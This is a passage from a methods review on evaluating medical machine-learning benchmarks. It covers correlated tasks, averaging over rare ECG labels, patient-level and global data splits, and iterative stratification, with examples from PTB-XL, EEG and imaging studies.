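The margins were also fairly weakly clustered. If they followed a normal distribution, a drop from 0.34 to 0.29 would correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. At $r = 0.25$, three datasets from one source provide as much evidence as two independent ones, so counting them as three would overstate the evidence and counting them as one would understate it. Medical tasks that reuse the same patients with nearly the same labels could easily have a higher correlation.

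### Averages over ECG labels

Macro-AUROC also averages over related tasks, because all its labels share the same test patients. Berger and colleagues surveyed 28 papers on ECG encoders, and 25 used macro-AUROC as their main result. Ten of the 28 gave no results for individual labels, and 12 gave no confidence intervals for their main results.

In PTB-XL's standard test set, 13 labels have fewer than ten positive recordings, yet each counts as much as a common label in the macro-AUROC. One label in the form task, premature complexes (early heartbeats), has only one positive recording. The encoders KED and MERL scored 0.97 and 0.76 on this label. How they ranked that single ECG shifts the difference between their macro-AUROCs over 19 labels by 0.011, while the total difference is only 0.002.

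Berger and colleagues recalculated the form scores without the four labels that had fewer than ten positive test recordings:

| Encoder | All 19 labels | Without the 4 rarest |
|---|---|---|
| MERL | 0.853 | 0.847 |
| KED | 0.851 | 0.862 |
| D-BETA | 0.845 | 0.855 |

MERL falls from first to third. The 95% confidence intervals of the three encoders overlap in both columns, so neither order is firm.

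Confidence intervals alone would not have solved the problem. KED's interval for premature complexes is narrow (0.96–0.98), but the test set has only one positive recording for that label. Resampling can only draw that recording again, so the interval leaves out most of the uncertainty about other patients. With three positives, as for non-specific ST elevation, KED's interval widens to 0.30–0.94. Leaving such labels out of the average, as Berger and colleagues recommend, is safer than relying on their intervals.

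KED and D-BETA often had the highest averages on the standard ECG benchmarks, but significance tests often could not distinguish them. Berger and colleagues also tested an encoder with random, untrained weights. On the superclass task, it scored 0.861, higher than the pretrained encoders CLOCS (0.821) and HeartLang (0.824).

### Averaging within families first

The simplest remedy is to average the results within each source family and then run the usual test with one number per family. Intharah and colleagues did this in their benchmark of 110 datasets from 36 families. The method doesn't require an estimate of $r$, and it prevents a source with many tasks from dominating. Its main drawback is that it gives no extra weight to a family with several tasks, even when those tasks are only weakly related.

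A more serious objection is that merging tasks discards real differences. If a model gains 0.03 on PTB-XL's subclass task and loses 0.03 on its rhythm task, the family's average change is zero, though a hospital that needs only one of those tasks would care about the difference. Intharah and colleagues found 14 yeast datasets in which the common class is from 2.5 to 41.4 times as large as the rare one. Averaging results across them would hide how a method's performance changes as imbalance increases, which may be what a researcher wants to know. This is a good reason to publish the separate results next to the family average, but it doesn't justify counting the 14 datasets as 14 independent results in a significance test.

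### Resampling patients once for all tasks

Another option is to keep every task in the average and calculate its uncertainty correctly. The method is a bootstrap, which imitates new test sets by resampling the existing one:

1. List all the test patients in a source, whichever tasks they belong to.
2. Draw the same number of patients from the list with replacement. A patient drawn twice counts twice, with all of their records each time.
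3. Use this one draw to compute both models' scores on every task, then the average difference between the models.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

Because every task uses the same draw of patients, the interval accounts for the correlation between tasks. Drawing patients separately for each task would ignore that correlation and usually make the interval too narrow. If a benchmark has several sources, the procedure draws patients separately within each source.

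Each draw must select patients rather than records. One of the private datasets that Berger and colleagues used has 913,420 ECGs from 82,244 patients, or about 11 per patient. The formula for $k_{\text{eff}}$ also applies to ECGs from the same patient. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, 11 ECGs would give less information than two independent ones, and intervals based on drawing single ECGs would need to be about 2.4 times as wide.

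Intharah and colleagues' review provides a real example of how much the choice of unit matters, with papers in place of patients. The new method beat SMOTE in 79.0% of the 1,395 published comparisons that had a winner. Treating the comparisons as independent would give a 95% interval of about 76.9% to 81.1%. Intharah and colleagues instead resampled whole papers and got 73.3% to 84.5%, which is about as wide as the interval that 200 independent comparisons would give.

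Resampling patients only accounts for uncertainty about which patients were in the test set, so it can't show whether a model would keep its lead in another hospital. To support a claim about new sources, researchers need to resample whole families, as Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues did, but this works poorly with only a few families.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates how much results vary between and within families, rather than assuming that related tasks are either independent or identical. Let $d_{fi}$ be one method's advantage over another on task $i$ of family $f$:

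$$d_{fi} = \mu + u_f + e_{fi}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall advantage, $u_f$ is an effect shared by all tasks in a family, and $e_{fi}$ is specific to one task. If the last two have variances $\tau^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, then $r = \tau^2/(\tau^2 + \sigma_e^2)$. When the model estimates $\mu$, a family of $k$ tasks gets $k_{\text{eff}}$ times the weight of a single-task family. For the three Organ datasets among the 12 in MedMNIST v2, that gives:

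| Correlation $r$ | Effective number of Organ tasks | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 10% |

Counting every task equally and counting every family equally are the two ends of this range. The value of $r$ is hard to estimate. In this example, only one family has more than one task, so the data give almost no information about how much results vary within families. A designer in this case could report the average for several values of $r$ and check whether the leading method changes.

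Shi and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model that gave each benchmark its own baseline score, because differences between benchmarks accounted for 75% of the variance. These baselines stop hard and easy benchmarks from distorting the comparison. To allow for shared sources, a model would also need a term for how each method's advantage varies between families, like $u_f$ above.

### Reporting each task

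Reporting every task separately avoids the weighting problem and shows the differences that an average hides. It also lets researchers use a more suitable score for each task. For complete left bundle branch block, a conduction fault, all six encoders that Berger and colleagues tested had an AUROC of at least 0.97. But their AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, ranged from 0.68 to 0.97. AUPRC drops when many of a model's positive predictions are false.

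Testing each label separately has the drawback of requiring many comparisons. With 59 labels and a significance threshold of 0.05, two equally good models would show about three false differences on average. Because the labels share patients, these false differences may also appear together and look like a consistent pattern. Researchers therefore need to correct for the number of tests or choose the few most important labels before looking at the results.

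A benchmark built entirely from PTB-XL has only one source family, so averaging within families leaves a single number and makes a statistical test across datasets impossible. Resampling patients still gives a confidence interval for that number, but the interval only supports claims about patients like those in PTB-XL.

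## Choosing the unit that a split must keep together

Resampling patients shows how uncertain a score is, but it can't correct a score that is too high. A score is usually too high if the model has to work on new patients but the split puts records from the same patient in both the training and test sets.

### How recognising a person raises the score

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that has to detect Parkinson's disease from walking speed, using ten records from each of four people. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. The rule "slow walkers have the disease" is right about the fastest and slowest person and wrong about the other two, so its accuracy is 50%. But if the 40 records are split at random, the model can learn that anyone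 who walks at exactly 0.4 is healthy. Its accuracy then rises to 100%, but only because it has learned to identify these four people, which doesn't help it diagnose anyone else.

Random splits produce this overlap very easily. If a fraction $q$ of the records goes to training, a test record from a patient with $m$ records has at least one companion in the training part with probability of about

$$1-(1-q)^{m-1}$$

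If a random split puts 80% of the recordings in training, a test recording from a patient with two recordings has an 80% chance of sharing that patient with a training recording. For a patient with six recordings, the chance is 99.97%. In the first release of PTB-XL, 23% of recordings come from patients with more than one, so roughly a fifth of the test recordings would share a patient with a training recording. The risk is far greater in datasets of brain signals, because researchers cut each long recording into many short segments.

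Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, measured the effect on a depression dataset. An EEG (electroencephalogram) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They cut resting EEGs from 33 people with major depression and 30 without into 8,267 two-second segments, about 131 per person. They trained a logistic regression on the signal's strength in standard frequency bands and repeated each type of split ten times. For the per-person scores, they averaged the predictions over each person's test segments.

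| Method | AUROC per segment | AUROC per person |
|---|---|---|
| Segments split at random | 0.9996 | 1.000 |
| Each person kept on one side | 0.939 | 0.959 |
| Classifier trained only to recognise people | not reported | 1.000 |

Ugail and colleagues trained the classifier in the last row to identify which of the 63 people a segment came from, without using any diagnoses. They then converted its predictions into those people's diagnoses. Its perfect score shows that recognizing people alone can explain the result of the random split. The EEG may still contain signs of depression, since the depression model scored 0.939 on people who weren't in its training data.

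The 0.061 difference in AUROC is substantial because the score had little room to rise. When no person appeared in both the training and test data, the model misranked about six in every 100 pairs of a depressed and a healthy segment, compared with about four in 10,000 under the random split. A stable score is not evidence of a sound split, since the random split's scores also varied much less across repeats, with a standard deviation of 0.0004 compared with 0.045.

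Recognition can also last for months. In another dataset, with 15 people recorded four times over 199 days, differences between people made up 70% of the variance in the features and differences between sessions only 2%. A classifier trained on the first day's recordings identified people on day 200 with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each person) of 75%, where chance is 7%. Splitting a patient's recordings by date therefore doesn't prevent recognition, and neither does splitting them by activity. A classifier trained on 103 people at rest identified them with a balanced accuracy of 50% when they did or imagined movements, where chance is 1%.

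### Labels that change within a person

A depression label in this dataset is fixed for each person, but leakage doesn't require a fixed label. Mousavi, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram*, used 30-second ECGs that people recorded at home within a few minutes of measuring their blood pressure. These are the correlations between estimated and measured pressure:

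| Group and pressure | Record-level split | Subject-wise split |
|---|---|---|
| Men, systolic | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Men, diastolic | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Women, systolic | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Women, diastolic | 0.65 | 0.38 |

Blood pressure changes from hour to hour, but each person also has a usual level, which a model can estimate if it identifies the person. However, the record-level run used all 100,830 records from the men, while the subject-wise run used at most six per man, 20,107 in total. Some of the gap may come from the extra data, or from a few people with very many records (one had 3,689).

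With the subject-wise split, the model's estimates of men's systolic pressure were off by 11.82 mmHg on average. Always guessing the average pressure in the training data would have been off by 12.34 mmHg, so the ECG was almost no help with new people.

Leakage can occur even when a person's identity gives no clue to the label. Saeb and colleagues used a dataset in which 30 people carried a smartphone while doing the same six activities, such as sitting, walking and climbing stairs. A model trained on some of a person's walking can classify the rest of it more easily. With only two people, the error was 2% with a record-level split and 27% with a subject-wise split. With 30 people, the subject-wise error fell to about 7%, while the record-level error barely changed.

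To find out which estimate was closer to the truth, Saeb and colleagues simulated patients and healthy people. Each feature's value was a sum of four parts:

$$\text{value} = 0.5D + bP + cR + 0.1E$$

Here $D$ is the disease effect, 1 for a patient and −1 for a healthy person, $P$ is a person's constant peculiarity, $R$ varies from record to record, and $E$ is the same for everyone. They varied the weights $b$ and $c$ from 0 to 2 and tested every trained model on ten new simulated people. The subject-wise error was close to the error on the new people, and the record-level error was far too low. When personal peculiarities were large and subjects few, the record-level error stayed low because the training data already reflected nearly everyone's $P$. The gap shrank as the number of subjects rose from 4 to 32, but didn't disappear.

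Splitting by record was a common mistake at the time. Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors for clinical prediction and found that 28 had split this way. The median error in those papers was 5.6%, compared with 13.0% in papers that had split by subject. The papers studied different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference. Both groups received about the same number of citations, which suggests that readers were not discounting the record-level results.

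### The levels of grouping

A designer could split medical data at several levels. The rule is to keep together all the data from whatever will be new when people use the model.

| Unit kept together | What the two sides can still share | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Crop (a patch of an image) | Neighbouring patches of one image | Finishing a partly labelled image |
| Slice | Adjacent, nearly identical slices of one scan | Finishing a partly labelled scan |
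| Scan | Other scans of the same patient | Later scans of known patients |
| Lesion | Other lesions of the same patient | New lesions in known patients |
| Patient | The hospital's machines and procedures | New patients at the same hospitals |
| Hospital | National practice, makes of scanner | New hospitals |

If several of these units will be new, the split should be by the largest one. A tool for new patients at new hospitals needs a split by hospital, which also keeps each patient's data together unless the patient attended more than one hospital. One scan can show several lesions and one lesion can appear in several scans, so neither unit always contains the other, but a split by patient keeps both together. A split by image can put photographs of the same skin lesion in both the training and test sets, as happened in DermaMNIST, one of the MedMNIST v2 datasets.

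The intended use should determine the unit, even if the dataset makes another unit more convenient. Suppose a hospital wants a model to read every scan of its new patients. If the designer keeps each scan's data together but not each patient's, a patient's January scan can be in the training set and their March scan in the test set. Both scans may show the same old fracture, implant or tumour, and the test score will then include cases the model has effectively already seen.

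The validation set needs to be split by the same unit as the test set. If validation patients also appear in training, developers will tend to choose the version of the model that is best at recognising individual patients. A test set that shares no patients with training will still give a fair score for that version, but a better version may have been available.

### The dispute over subject-wise splitting

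Saeb and colleagues' paper led to an argument with its reviewers about how to split data in cross-validation. Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017) published the argument as *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*.

Max Little argued that subject-wise splitting can itself give the wrong answer, because records can cluster by person and still be statistically independent. In speech recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, he found that successive values from the same person had an average correlation of only 0.06, although each person's range of values was distinct. For such data, he argued, a random split gives two parts with the same distribution, as the theory of cross-validation requires, but a subject-wise split does not. A model tested with a subject-wise split may then do badly because its training data lack a pattern that only the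 held-out person shows.

Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, wrote down a model that helps to locate the disagreement. In its linear form, the outcome is

$$y = Xw + Zu + e$$

where $X$ holds the measured features, $w$ their weights, $Z$ records which subject each row comes from, $u$ holds each subject's own offset, and $e$ is noise. If the model will be used on known patients, it can learn their offsets from past data, and the test should allow this. For a new patient the offset is unknown, so the test has to average over people the model hasn't seen.

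Little's random split therefore gives a valid estimate of how well the model will do on more records from the same people. The independence he found in the speech data doesn't make the estimate valid for new patients, because the model doesn't know a new patient's average, even if that patient's records vary independently around it. Saeb and colleagues replied that if a study recruits its subjects at random, a person left out of training is equivalent to a future patient. They added that a small study with a record-level split could appear to diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses.

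The objection about missing patterns is partly right when there are few subjects. In the activity data, the subject-wise error fell from 27% to 7% as the training set included more people, so a test that trains on half of a small group may overestimate the error of a model trained on the whole group. Training on more of the people in each round reduces this problem. But a model trained on very few people will do badly on new ones, so a high error in that case is not a fault of the split.

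Little correctly argued that a subject-wise split doesn't remove other confounds (factors that vary with the diagnosis and that a model can detect instead). If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a model can score well by detecting age, even on people it has never seen, and readers may trust the result precisely because the split was subject-wise. He suggested running both kinds of split and investigating any gap between them. This is an easy way to check whether the model recognizes individuals, but it can miss the age problem because age could raise both scores equally.

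Saeb and colleagues also conceded that developers who keep adjusting a model after seeing its test results are using information from the test subjects, even if they carefully keep those subjects out of the training data. They recommended large test sets isolated from the start, or a replication study registered in advance. They still objected to record-level splitting for diagnosis, and asked for a chance to bet against the shares of any start-up that relied on it.

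### When the model may know the patient

Some models are meant to learn about one person. A phone app might collect a user's sleep and movement data for a month and then track that user's mood. Leaving the user out of training would test how well the model predicts the mood of someone it has no data on, which the app will never have to do. The appropriate split is by time, with earlier records for training and later ones for testing. Saeb and colleagues noted that a random split is still wrong here because it lets the model use a user's later records to predict earlier ones.

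*Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* (2026), a review of studies on mental health around childbirth, includes both kinds of model. One study trained and tested a separate model for each participant, so it intentionally had the same person on both sides of the split. Two others pooled everyone's data and split it at random, which could put one participant's days on both sides. Another held out whole participants for testing, and one didn't report whether it had kept participants together. A reader can't compare the scores from these studies without knowing whether each model was tested on people it had trained on or on new people.

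Overlap can also occur, less obviously, between a test set and the pool of cases a system retrieves from. *TEMMED-BENCH* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that read both images and text can describe how a patient's chest X-ray has changed since the previous visit. It contains 18,144 cases, each with two X-rays and a report on the changes. The test set has 1,000 cases, and the other 17,144 form a pool in which a system can look up the most similar case and show it to the model before it answers. The split is by case, so the pool may contain other visits by a test patient. Zhang and colleagues allowed this deliberately because doctors also consult a patient's other visits.

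They also checked whether the overlap inflates scores. The top retrieved case came from the same patient for 185 of the 2,000 yes-or-no questions. They then removed all same-patient cases from the pool and tested two models again, with these accuracies when the model saw both the retrieved images and the report:

| Model | No retrieval | Same patient allowed | Same patient excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
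| HealthGPT | 46.30% | 69.90% | 69.25% |
| GPT-4o | 51.65% | 64.85% | 64.60% |

Overlap doesn't explain the benefit of retrieval in this benchmark, but the overall averages understate how much overlap affects the questions that have a same-patient match. HealthGPT's loss of 0.65 points is 13 questions out of 2,000. Only the 185 questions with a same-patient match received a different retrieved case, and accuracy on those fell by about seven points. The problem could be much larger in a benchmark where most questions retrieved the same patient.

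The comparison with a doctor's practice is also imperfect. The pool can include records of later visits, which a doctor would not have. The instructions with each question describe the retrieved case as coming from "another patient", which gives the model no basis for using it as medical history. The check covers only retrieval. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned HealthGPT on the pool and scored it on the test set, and removing cases from the pool at test time would not reverse the effect of training on them. A designer who wants to test the use of medical history could retrieve only earlier visits, label them as the patient's own, and keep test patients out of the training data.

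### Identity in the features

A patient-level split stops a model from recalling a test patient's label, but it doesn't remove identity from the model's features. In *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, Lin, Wu and Jung (2026) examined three pretrained EEG encoders, LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE, on four small datasets. One dataset labelled 17 people for chronic stress. An earlier evaluation on it, with the same people in training and test, had reported a balanced accuracy of 0.9047. That was the best of four random splits, and the worst gave 0.67. When Lin and colleagues made sure that no person appeared in both training and test, the three encoders scored between 0.43 and 0.50, no better than guessing.

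They then measured how much of the variation in each encoder's features came from differences between people. In all 12 pairings of encoder and dataset, the share was 13 to 89 times what random numbers would give. Some excess is expected, since people's heads and brains differ. More worryingly, fine-tuning increased the share due to identity in every pairing, by 10 to 63 percentage points. The share due to the label rose consistently only in the two datasets where earlier research had found an EEG sign of the condition, and by 8.4 points at most.

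Strong identity features can lower a subject-wise score, so their presence doesn't mean that the score is inflated. One dataset has recordings of each person at rest and doing mental arithmetic, and the task is to tell the two states apart. When Lin and colleagues removed the feature directions that best separated one person from another, balanced accuracy rose by 6 to 12 percentage points, and with LaBraM it rose from 0.755 to 0.875.

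The same test can't show what a model has learned about a fixed diagnosis. In the dataset on Alzheimer's disease, each person is either a patient or healthy throughout, so the difference between the groups is also a difference between people. Removing everything that separates people would remove the diagnosis too. A good subject-wise score shows that the model can classify new people from a similar population, but not whether it relies on the disease or on something that accompanies it, such as age. Distinguishing these possibilities requires other evidence, such as a match with known physiological changes.

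### Hospitals and very small groups

Hospitals use different machines and settings and see different kinds of patients, and a patient-level split leaves these differences in both the training and test sets. Suppose 80% of the patients from hospital A have a disease and 20% of those from hospital B, with equal numbers from each. A model that can only tell which hospital a scan came from would rank 64% of positive-negative pairs correctly and tie on another 32%, for an AUROC of 0.80. Its AUROC at a third hospital would be 0.5, because it could not tell those scans apart.

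Testing on whole hospitals that were absent from training would expose this. Varoquaux describes doing so in an autism study that used brain scans from several sites, to see whether the signs of autism carried over to new sites. He also describes a confound that splitting by site might miss. Older people tend to move more in a scanner, and movement blurs the image, so a model could estimate age partly from the blur. To rule this out, he and his colleagues tested their model on a subset of people chosen so that age and movement were unrelated.

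With very few subjects, no choice of unit gives a useful estimate. If a model classified 17 new people and got about half of them right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would extend roughly 24 percentage points either way. Leaving out one person at a time gives more rounds of testing but no more people. If each person has a fixed diagnosis, it also makes AUROC impossible to calculate within a round, because the test part contains only patients or only healthy people. Varoquaux advises against such tiny test parts and recommends repeated splits that each hold out 10% to 20% of the data. For 17 people that means two or three at a time, which is hardly better. TissueMNIST has only three specimens, one each for training, validation and testing, so a specimen-level score would mostly reflect which specimen was used for testing.

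## Assigning each patient to one side for every task

A benchmark can split each task by patient and still have cross-task leakage. If the designer draws each split separately, a patient held out for testing in one task will often be in the training data of another.

### How often separate splits collide

Suppose a benchmark has four tasks on the same patients, and its designer draws a new random 80/20 split of the patients for each task. Take any test patient of task A. The split for task B was drawn without regard to A, so this patient is in B's training data with probability 0.8. To stay out of the training data of B, C and D, the patient has to land in all three test sets. The probability of being in at least one of the three training sets is therefore

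$$1 - 0.2^3 = 0.992$$

With the 18,869 patients in PTB-XL, each task would have about 3,774 test patients, and only about 30 of them would be missing from the training data of all three other tasks.

The tasks don't have to cover exactly the same people for this to happen. If a fraction $c_j$ of task A's patients also have data for task $j$, and each split puts a fraction $q$ of patients in training, the probability is roughly

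$$1 - \prod_j (1 - q\,c_j)$$

With three other tasks that each include half of A's patients, this is $1 - 0.6^3$, or 0.78. Larger test sets help little, because the figure is still 0.875 with 50/50 splits and complete overlap.

Even if every task uses the same random seed, a patient can end up in the training set for one task and the test set for another. A seed makes the shuffle of a given list repeatable, but tasks with different patient lists get unrelated shuffles. PTB-XL's form and superclass tasks, for example, would have different lists.

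### When a collision matters

These collisions are harmless if each task trains its own model from scratch, or if the tasks share a frozen encoder that never trained on the benchmark's patients. (Whether the encoder met those patients in pretraining is a separate problem.)

They cause leakage when the tasks train a shared encoder, either all at once (joint training) or one after another.

Leakage can also occur when one model's output becomes another's input. In *GenFAR*, Bashyam, Erus and colleagues (2026) trained networks on brain scans from 49,246 people for 17 tasks, including age, dementia and diabetes. In one version, the tasks form a sequence, and each network receives the scan together with the features that all earlier networks computed from it. This raised the AUROC for diabetes from 0.635 to 0.717. Such a system needs to keep each person on the same side, training or test, for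 every task in the sequence. Otherwise, someone in the diabetes test set could have helped to train the age network, and the diabetes network would receive features already fitted to that person.

### One patient table

The remedy is a global partition, a single assignment of patients that every task inherits:

1. Make a table with one row for every patient who appears in any task. Merge the identifiers if different tasks use different ones for the same person.
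2. Add each patient's number of records, the tasks they belong to and their labels in every task.
3. Assign each patient once, to training, validation or test, and publish the assignment with the benchmark.
4. Give every record its patient's assignment, and only then build the samples for each task.
5. For every pair of tasks, count the patients who are in the test set of one and the training or validation set of the other. Include each task paired with itself. Every count should be zero.

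The order in step 4 matters most when a sample combines several records. *A Vision-language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology* (2026) describes a system that compares medical images. Its tasks are built from pairs and triplets of images and from questions about them. The developers split the patients first, then required both images in a pair to come from the same part of the split. If they had paired patients at random and then split the patients 80/20, 32% of the pairs would have had one patient in training and one in testing.

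Zeros in step 5 only show that the identifiers don't overlap. If a person has a different identifier at each of two hospitals, the table will count them as two patients. Some sources have no identifiers. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) describes a test whose developers split by patient where they could and otherwise kept groups of nearly identical images together. They also compared digital fingerprints of 6,849 images and found one that appeared in two sets. They note that two dissimilar images of the same patient could still end up on different sides.

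If another benchmark already uses the same source dataset, a designer can adopt that benchmark's patient split. The training data for *RadSight* (2026), a model that reads medical scans, include a collection of abdominal scans that the DeepTumorVQA benchmark also uses. RadSight's developers copied DeepTumorVQA's patient-level split exactly, so none of the benchmark's evaluation patients entered the training data.

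### Balancing many labels at once

Random assignment in step 3 works well for common labels but can fail for rare ones. If three patients have a condition and each has a 20% chance of going to the test set, there is a 51% chance ($0.8^3$) that the test set has none of them. AUROC is then undefined for that label.

When each patient has one label, the usual solution is stratification, which splits the positive and negative patients separately in the same proportions. Stratifying separately for each of many labels would produce a different split for each, which would again put some patients in the training set for one task and the test set for another. Another option is to group patients with exactly the same combination of labels and split each group, but this often fails because most combinations are too rare. *On the Stratification of Multi-Label Data* (Sechidis, Tsoumakas and Vlahavas,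 2011) gives the example of a collection of 8,000 photographs with 93 labels, which had 7,366 different combinations.

They proposed a method called iterative stratification. It first computes how many positives of each label every part should receive, which is the label's total multiplied by the part's share of the data. Then it repeats three steps:

1. Choose the label with the fewest unassigned positives.
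2. Give each of those positives to the part that still needs the most of that label. If parts tie, choose the one that needs the most cases overall, and if they still tie, choose at random.
3. After each assignment, reduce that part's needs for all the labels the case has.

This example has 15 patients, one record each, and an 80/20 split. Three patients have heart block, five have had an infarction, and eight are normal. Patient 3 has both heart block and an infarction. The "need" column shows how many more patients with the current label each part should receive.

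| Patient | Current label | Need (training / test) | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heart block | 2.4 / 0.6 | Training |
| 2 | Heart block | 1.4 / 0.6 | Training |
| 3 | Heart block | 0.4 / 0.6 | Test |
| 4 to 7 | Infarction | 4 / 0, falling to 1 / 0 | Training |
| 8 to 12 | Normal | 6.4 / 1.6, falling to 2.4 / 1.6 | Training |
| 13 | Normal | 1.4 / 1.6 | Test |
| 14 | Normal | 1.4 / 0.6 | Training |
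| 15 | Normal | 0.4 / 0.6 | Test |

The test set should have one infarction patient. Patient 3 is used for this, so the other four go to training. The final test set has three patients, with one case of heart block, one infarction and two normal ECGs.

This works because the algorithm starts with the rarest label. If it had started with infarction, it could have put patient 3 in training, leaving only two patients to balance heart block. A common label usually has enough unassigned patients left to correct an imbalance.

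However, the method can't make up for a shortage of positive patients. If only two patients had heart block, the needs would be 1.6 for training and 0.4 for testing, so both patients would go to training and the test set would have none. With ten equal parts, or folds, a label found in four patients must be missing from at least six folds. The designer then has to merge the label into a broader one, leave it out of the scored tasks, or force a patient into the test set and accept a very uncertain score.

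Sechidis and colleagues compared iterative stratification with random splitting and with splitting by label combination on 13 datasets. On nine of these, they made ten folds and counted how often a fold had no positives for a label. For a collection of emails with 53 labels, this happened in 95 of 530 cases with random splitting, 88 with splitting by label combination and 47 with iterative stratification. For the 8,000 photographs, the counts were 4, 4 and 0 out of 930.

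This made the folds slightly uneven in size. In one collection of 5,000 images, the folds differed from their target of 500 images by about four on average, which hardly matters. Splitting by combination kept the label proportions closer in three datasets with few combinations relative to their size, such as one with 15 combinations among 2,407 images. Scores generally varied most from fold to fold with random splitting.

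Even when each label is balanced separately, two labels that often occur together can be unevenly split as a pair. Szymański and Kajdanowicz (2017), in *A Network Perspective on Stratification of Multi-Label Data*, extended the method to balance pairs of labels too. This could help benchmarks that score combinations, such as infarction with an irregular rhythm, but pairs are rarer than single labels, so their positive examples run out sooner.

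The free Python package *iterative-stratification* implements the 2011 method. To keep all of a patient's records on the same side, a designer can give it one row per patient and mark a label as present if any of the patient's records has it. This balances the number of positive patients but not necessarily the number of positive records, since one patient may have ten ECGs and another only one.

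### How PTB-XL built its ten folds

Wagner and colleagues adapted iterative stratification to handle patients with several recordings. For each patient, they combined the statements from all of the patient's ECGs into one list, keeping repeats. They added the patient's sex and age, with age in five bands of 20 years, so that the method would balance these like any other label. The algorithm then started with the rarest label, took each patient who had it and gave all of that patient's ECGs to the fold that needed the label most. It broke ties by trying to even out fold sizes.

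Wagner and colleagues also restricted folds 9 and 10 to "clean" patients, meaning those for whom a human had definitely checked the labels on every ECG. They recommend fold 10 for testing and fold 9 for validation, which leaves folds 1 to 8 for training.

This makes the test labels more reliable, but the test patients are not a random sample of the collection. Automatic reports became more common towards the end of the recording period, so later ECGs are probably under-represented in the test fold. Patients with many ECGs may be too, since a single unchecked recording disqualifies them. Still, Wagner and colleagues found that the clean folds matched the overall distribution of labels and sexes well.

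The stratification used all 71 statements, so the same folds work for every task built from them. Zhou and colleagues used these folds for all four of their tasks. *Homeostasis-Inspired, Quality-Adaptive Preprocessing for Multi-Label ECG Diagnosis* reports that the folds give 17,084 training, 2,146 validation and 2,158 test recordings for the superclass task.

Even with careful balancing, the test fold has very few positives for rare labels. Third-degree heart block, in which electrical signals from the upper chambers of the heart fail to reach the lower ones, appears in only 16 recordings in the first release, so a test fold with an even tenth of them would have one or two.

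### Benchmarks with a global partition

Yang and colleagues divided the CT scans the same way for all four Organ datasets in MedMNIST v2, with 115 for training, 16 for validation and 70 for testing. If they had split each dataset independently in these proportions, a test scan from one would have had a 92% chance of being in the training data of at least one of the other three. A model trained on all four could then have been trained on axial slices of a patient's liver and tested on coronal slices of the same liver.

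Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026), in *Synthetic Hospital*, built a benchmark from the records of 1,268 invented patients, so that anyone could use it without privacy restrictions. Each task sample inherits its patient's place:

| Part | Patients | Task samples |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 200 | 1,859 |
| Training | 800 | 7,619 |
| Held out | 268 | 2,536 |

The samples cover diagnosis, two kinds of summary, finding evidence in the record and working out why a doctor ordered a scan. Each patient has nine or ten samples on average, so splitting the samples individually would have put nearly every patient on both sides of the split.

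Invented patients need an extra precaution because two patients' records could be made from the same source. Park and colleagues made the records from 5,602 questions in the style of American medical licensing exams, and used each question for only one patient. Otherwise, a patient-level split could have put the same case description in both training and testing. Some overlap in diagnoses is intentional, because a model should be able to apply what it has learned about a disease to a new patient. In the held-out part, 54% of the diagnoses also occur in training, and the other 46% test whether the model can handle diseases that are absent from training.

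In *EchoMERIT*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 76 tasks involving echocardiography, or ultrasound of the heart. Some tasks use a patient's full examination, some use a single video clip, some ask for measurements on the image and some use only text. The researchers split a single table of 91,373 patients for all tasks from their main hospital source. Three image-measurement tasks use data from other collections, with their official splits. The researchers also reserved all 582 patients from an outside benchmark for testing.

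Their system has several parts that learn from each other's output, and one part corrects the measurements that another makes. If the corrector has trained on a patient, its corrections for that patient will be unusually good, and a planner that learns from them will rely on the corrector too much. A global partition alone would not prevent this, because all the patients involved are on the training side. Liang and colleagues therefore divided the training patients into five groups and corrected each group's data with a model fitted on the other four.

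The size of the patient table is a poor guide to the amount of test data. Only 426 of the patients have heart images used in these tasks, and 50 of those are test patients. The main test on full examinations has 242 questions from 48 patients and covers 63 kinds of task, an average of fewer than four questions per kind. One version of the system scored 68.6% on this test, with a 95% confidence interval from about 62% to 75%.

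### The 12-in-1 audit

Researchers working on images and text ran into cross-task leakage by 2019, when they began training single models on many datasets at once. In *12-in-1*, Lu, Goswami and colleagues (2019) trained one model on twelve datasets of photographs paired with text. Different teams had made these datasets, often by writing new questions or descriptions for photographs already in use. Each dataset kept its own training and test images apart, but nobody had systematically checked for overlap between datasets.

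Lu and colleagues computed the share of each dataset's test images that appeared in the training or validation data of every other. Here are some of the results:

| Test images from | VQA2.0 | COCO | Visual Genome | GuessWhat | Flickr30k | SNLI-VE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (match captions to photos) | 100% | 0% | 43% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| RefCOCO (find the object described) | 100% | 100% | 36% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
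| GuessWhat (find an object from a dialogue) | 100% | 96% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Visual7W (point to the answer) | 50% | 48% | 100% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Flickr30k (match captions to photos) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| SNLI-VE (check a statement against a photo) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| VQA2.0 (answer questions) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

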